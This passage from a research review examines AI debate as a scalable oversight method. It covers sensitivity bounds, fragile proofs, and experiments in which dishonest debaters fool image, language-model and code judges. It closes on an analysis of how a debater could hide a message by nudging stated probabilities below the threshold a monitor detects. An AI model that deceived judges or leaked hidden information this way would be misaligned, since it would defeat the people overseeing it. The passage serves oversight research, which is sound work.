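A similar calculation links ρ to the spot checks in *How to Avoid Debate*. Suppose a computation uses N human answers and its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of them change. Every sensitive block therefore contains more than εN answers. If each answer has a dual weight of 1/(εN), every sensitive block has a total weight of more than 1, and the weights of all N answers add up to 1/ε. So ρ is at most 1/ε, which is small when the computation is robust.

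The reverse isn't true. Suppose Alice lists 99 sub-claims but the rule uses only the first. Changing that one answer reverses the conclusion, so the computation isn't robust. But ρ is 1, because Bob can put all the weight on the first sub-claim and find the lie every time. If the judge instead spot-checked every answer with equal probability, most of the questions would be about the 98 answers the rule ignores.

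Uneven weights also help in the tree with three levels. A lie there needs at least 4,913 false answers among the 970,299 at the bottom. If the verifier chose among them with equal probability, it would need about 910 human answers for 99% confidence, compared with 268 under Bob's weights. Alice would also have to produce the entire list before the checks began. With random draws she answers only 297 sub-claims per run and never writes out most of the tree.

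However, *How to Avoid Debate* handles some computations that don't fit this framework. It starts from an explicit description of the whole computation, while Li and colleagues require a single agreed rule that applies at every step.

### Should the rules exclude fragile arguments?

Li and colleagues consider it natural for Alice to lose when her argument is too sensitive, because people's judgements are imprecise. If raters judge each of 99 sub-claims with 99% accuracy and their errors are independent, they get all 99 right only 37% of the time. But their errors almost never change the result of a 66 to 33 vote.

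The protocol tolerates imprecise judgements less than this argument suggests. It assumes that the oracle's answers are fixed, and it rejects Alice if she loses a single run. If raters gave an unexpected answer 1% of the time, an honest Alice would win all 268 runs only about 7% of the time. The verifier could allow a few losses, but it would then need more than a thousand runs to distinguish an honest Alice who loses 1% of runs from a liar who may lose fewer than 3%.

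The main drawback of excluding fragile arguments is that it excludes long proofs, which was also Beth Barnes's objection to the stability condition. Because the revised definition lets ρ exceed 1, it no longer rules out every proof, but checking one still takes many judgements. Suppose Alice repeatedly halves a proof of about a million steps, and both halves must always be correct. At each split ρ is only 2, which most limits on ρ would allow. After 20 levels, however, ρ^d is about a million, so checking random draws takes about as many judgements as checking every step.

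Extra proofs of the same theorem don't necessarily help, just as extra raters for each clause don't make a contract robust. Suppose Alice gives three proofs of 1,000 steps each, and the verifier accepts the theorem if at least two are valid. To get a false theorem accepted, Alice needs two errors, but they could be anywhere among the 3,000 steps. Checking one random step then finds an error with probability 1 in 1,500, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a single proof with one error.

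In the comments on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Thomas Kwa asked which claims might have no stable argument. Barnes answered that an argument has to be both stable and compact, that improving one often worsens the other, and that what matters is how quickly the debate reveals who is dishonest. Irving added that Alice must also know the answers to her sub-claims. Any problem can be rewritten as a polynomial over a finite field, which always supplies plenty of independent evidence, but that evidence is useless in a debate if Alice can't work it out.

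Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean, so that people judge only the less precise ones. A longer proof would then require no more human judgements. This doesn't help with a contract or a treaty, where every clause matters and only people can judge whether a clause is harmful.

Letting Bob waive the sensitivity check whenever he thinks he could recognise a flaw would still leave an honest Alice with a fragile argument losing, because a dishonest Bob would never waive it. The verifier would need the kind of test Barnes hoped for, which shows whether Bob could really have found a flaw.

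I think excluding all fragile arguments is too strict, because the one-query protocols already handle those that are short enough for Bob to check in full. He can easily check a contract of 3,000 clauses, or a proof of a million steps if he can predict human judgement accurately. The sensitivity limit is needed only when the tree is too large for him to check in full.

A developer could use both methods in one debate. Suppose two levels of 66 to 33 votes lead to 9,801 claims, and each claim depends on 3,000 steps that must all be correct. Checking everything would take Bob more than 29 million predictions. If he instead draws at random through the two votes and checks all 3,000 steps of the claim he reaches, 68 runs give 99% confidence. That takes about 204,000 predictions, and people answer at most 68 questions. But if each claim depended on a trillion such steps and only people could judge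 them, Bob couldn't check them all, and random draws would almost never find the flaw.

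## What have experiments with judges who see little shown?

The theorems prove that an honest debater has a winning strategy, but not that training will find it. No published experiment seems to have run the halving or cross-examination protocol as specified, with a human judge answering the single query. Brown-Cohen and colleagues were still asking in 2026 which of the theoretical protocols would work in practice.

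Several experiments test parts of the theory. The one-query protocols work only if a person can judge the disputed step without the rest of the transcript, the debaters predict that judgement well, copies of a debater give consistent answers, and Bob finds the flaw.

### A judge who sees four pixels

In the 2018 image experiment, Irving and colleagues used a small neural network as the judge and a picture of a handwritten digit in place of a long argument. The judge had learned to recognise digits from four or six bright pixels chosen at random. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels of their choice and could not lie about them. A search program with full access to the judge chose the moves, rather than trained models, so the experiment approximates perfect play and does not test training.

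| Pixels shown | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar can switch digits | Debate, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the last column, the liar is scored on whichever of the nine possible lies works best. With four pixels, debate alone adds about 12 percentage points, and making the liar commit to one digit adds another 25. The gain from commitment fits the theory of cross-examination, where the guarantee fails if Alice can change her story after seeing what Bob attacks.

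In many of the remaining errors, the judge mistook a 5 for an 8 or a 4 for a 9. An honest player could have ruled out an 8 by showing a dark pixel where an 8 has a stroke, but the rules allowed only bright pixels. The one-query protocols don't have this problem, because a false claim always leaves at least one step that refutes it.

A 2026 follow-up compared debate with consultancy, in which a single agent names an answer and picks the evidence for it. The judge saw four of the 36 squares in each picture of a digit, a piece of clothing or an everyday object. The experimenters also varied how hard the agents tried to win by making them choose at random among their better moves instead of always playing the best one (quantilization).

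When the judge was kept fixed, stronger consultants gave worse answers. They found unusual combinations of squares that fooled the judge, and the share of pictures they named correctly fell by 3 to 23 percentage points across six sets of images. Debate mostly prevented this decline, but it was never more than 2.9 points better than the much simpler method of averaging the judge's opinion over random selections of squares, without an agent. When the experimenters instead trained the judge on the games it would judge, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. On the digits, a judge that could also see the agent's answer was right 94.4% of the time with a consultant and at most 94.1% with debaters.

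The 2018 experiment compared debate only with random pixels, so the follow-up makes it weaker evidence for the theory. But pictures are a poor stand-in for long transcripts. A random patch of a digit usually gives some evidence of which digit it is, whereas a random step from a transcript with one error in a million almost never contains the error. Averaging over randomly chosen steps would therefore be useless, and Bob's ability to point at the right step would matter far more.

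Irving and colleagues also built a game for people that is closer to a one-query debate. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about it in ordinary language, and each may reveal one pixel to a judge who can't see the photograph. If Alice says a certain spot is the cat's green eye, Bob has to claim it is something else, perhaps a blade of grass. Alice then points out that grass would continue above or below the spot. The dispute narrows until it depends on the colour of one pixel, and whoever is lying about that pixel loses. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie once the players knew how to play, but they only played the game informally and gave no figures.

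### What a judge does with one checked fact

In the theory, a fixed rule turns the answer to a judgement query into a verdict. A judge with more freedom may misuse the answer, as the experiment in *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* shows. Two copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B debated each of 106 questions about three fictional continents three times. The debaters had a page-long description of the continent. The judge was either another copy of the same model or a smaller one with 8 billion parameters. It read only the debate, and could then ask a limited number of factual questions to another model that had the description.

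| Questions allowed | Liar's win rate, large judge | Liar's win rate, small judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

With one question, the large judge was fooled in about 28 of 318 debates, compared with six when it could check nothing. The zero in the last row comes from only 39 debates. If the true rate were still 5.3%, a sample that small would have no failures about one time in eight.

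The small judge's extra mistakes mostly came from checking a true but irrelevant claim by the liar, then trusting the liar on everything else. This can't happen in the cross-examination protocol, where Bob's whole case depends on the step he disputes. The result is therefore a reason for the rules, not the judge, to determine what to ask and what the answer means.

About 60% of the large judge's extra mistakes had a different cause, which is more worrying for the theory. The model answering the judge's questions made honest statements look false. In one case the judge asked whether the text said that a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The text said it had been paid and didn't mention a dispute, so the right reply was "not addressed", but the model replied "no". A wrong answer like this would decide a one-query debate.

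People have similar trouble when they judge a short claim out of context. In OpenAI's 2019 experiments, Barnes and colleagues first let people debate physics questions in free text. Even very capable, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the right answer. The dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones to stall.

Barnes and colleagues then made debaters narrow the dispute to one specific claim, and aimed for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Debaters had 250 characters for each argument, which was often too little to refer precisely to an unfamiliar concept. Judges were supposed to concentrate on the last round, but they could read the earlier ones because they might otherwise not understand the final claims. In practice, a single query may therefore have to include a good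 part of the debate, and a person needs more time to answer it.

### When the judge cannot read the text

Most early experiments with language models gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) both used reading-comprehension questions about long passages. Quanta Magazine describes a similar experiment in which a group at Anthropic used science fiction stories. In some debates the judge saw quotations verified against the story, and in others it saw none. When the debaters had been trained to be persuasive, language-model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% without debate. According to *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, making the debaters more persuasive also made the judge more accurate, as the theory predicts if honesty has the advantage.

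A verified quotation, like the disputed step in a one-query debate, is a small piece of evidence that the judge can trust without reading the rest. These experiments therefore support the idea that an honest debater can find the decisive piece. But finding a sentence in a story is easier than finding a hidden error in reasoning. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage of debate shrinks once the judge can read the passage, which suggests that some of the advantage came from looking up facts in the passage. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found smaller gains when they extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images, where the judge was a weaker model but could often see everything relevant.

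### Does a second model find the flaw?

Elasky and colleagues tested debate on problems whose answers software can check. One model wrote a program or answered a visual logic puzzle, and a second copy of that model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. The judge saw the whole problem, answer and debate, so the experiment tests how well a judge uses an objection, not how little it needs to read.

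The comparison was again consultancy, in which the first model defends its answer without a critic. The score below, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The last two columns come from *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by the same team (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal), and show how often judges that reached a correct verdict had checked the work.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score with debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
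|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant and came mainly from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. However, the first gain falls to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

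One success closely resembles a one-query debate. A program had to build a tree (a branching network) of n points in which certain sizes added up to a given total s. The program rejected only totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the problem's examples and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the wrong limit and gave a case with n = 3 and s = 3, where the total must be at least 5. The judge worked through that one case and rejected the program.

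In one failure with gpt-oss, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong output for n = 0. The judge drew up a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, which the program did not contain, and then dismissed the objection with high confidence. The critic lost because nobody checked the step it had identified. The theorems assume that the verifier always does this check, and for code a developer could enforce it by running the program on the disputed case.

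Whether debate helped depended on how much better the critic was than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the last two rows, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, but the judges also checked less, and five pairings are too few to tell which factor explains the results. All five debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them, which is encouraging for developers who want to use copies of one model as Alice and Bob. A copy can evidently find some of the errors the original makes, although the experiment doesn't measure how many they both miss.

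Speeches after the critic's first statement made almost no difference to the verdicts. When Elasky and colleagues removed them, the judges in the three successful pairings reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. The cross-examination protocol also allows Bob only one objection, so this result supports its design, at least for models that haven't been trained to debate.

### Predicting people and questioning copies

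None of these experiments measures how well debaters predict what people would say about single steps. The closest evidence comes from models that grade other models' answers. *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (2026) reports that, on three standard sets of questions, a method in which models argue over competing answers agrees with human judgements better than earlier methods did. These judgements are of whole answers, where moderate agreement can be useful, but one-query debate needs far greater accuracy. If Bob mispredicts people on one step in a thousand, independently each time, he has a 63% chance of seeing at least one error in a correct transcript of 1,000 judgements. When Alice's transcript does contain an error, he has to tell it apart from his own mistakes.

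An experiment could measure this fairly cheaply. Several people would answer each of a few thousand screening questions for a literature review, and models would predict the majority answers. The experimenters could then put one false answer into the record and measure how often a model picks it out. The model would need to distinguish errors in the record from its own errors, an ability that ordinary accuracy figures don't measure.

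There is also little evidence on whether copies stay consistent. The image experiment shows the value of commitment, but its rules enforced that commitment. Barnes and colleagues had the impression that cross-examination helped in their debates between people. Their rules let a debater put the same question to a copy about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. This helps expose a liar who improvises, but it also puts an honest debater at risk. If an honest copy words an answer badly 5% of the time, ten attempts give the opponent about a 40% chance of getting at least one badly worded answer to quote. Experimenters could now measure how often this happens with language models.

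### From a winning strategy to a trained one

The language-model experiments described so far mostly test debaters that were prompted, or trained only to persuade. Training on the outcomes of debates is harder, as Guan and Hou found with prover-estimator debate.

The large-scale example that looks most like debate is more encouraging. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model trained to write mathematical proofs and find faults in them. A critic rewarded for finding faults may invent them, so the developers added meta-verification, in which a model checks the critique. They report that this largely removed the invented faults and the system performs strongly on competition mathematics. Li and colleagues call the training debate-like because one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

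The verifier in that system judges complete proofs, and the developers used extra computation to label difficult proofs without human annotation. The result shows that a model can learn to report real flaws, as Bob must, but it doesn't test whether one human answer can settle a dispute. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case, because a valid proof already consists of steps that others can check.

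*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) proposes comparing training schemes by the difference between the score an agent gets for telling the truth and the score it gets for deceiving the judge. This difference is a better guide than the judge's accuracy to what training will reward, because a judge who is right most of the time can still give a clever liar a good score. The result still depends on how good the liars in the test are.

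Training could also find a winning strategy that isn't the honest one. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) mathematically analyses the protocol for random answers. In its example, Alice argues correctly that a bridge is unsafe but chooses her evidence to suggest that neglected maintenance is to blame, although nobody asked her about the cause. In the protocol, she can do something similar by shifting every probability she states very slightly up or down, depending on a hidden message.

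If the shift is smaller than 1/(16d), where d is the precision parameter that grows with the Lipschitz constant K, an honest Bob will almost never have grounds to stop her. Her chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the true probability that the computation accepts. With K = 1, the largest such shift is about 0.04 percentage points. The leaked information grows with the number of steps times the square of the shift, so leaking one bit would take very roughly six million steps, ignoring constants.

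Holland and colleagues suggest letting Bob also object when Alice's figures have leaned the same way over the last W steps. This catches shifts of 1/(d√W) or more, so W must be at least 256 to catch the shifts she could otherwise make safely. The verifier must then estimate the true probability at every step in that window, not just at one disputed step. For steps that call for human judgement, that means at least 256 polls, and with the published constants even one poll takes millions of answers.
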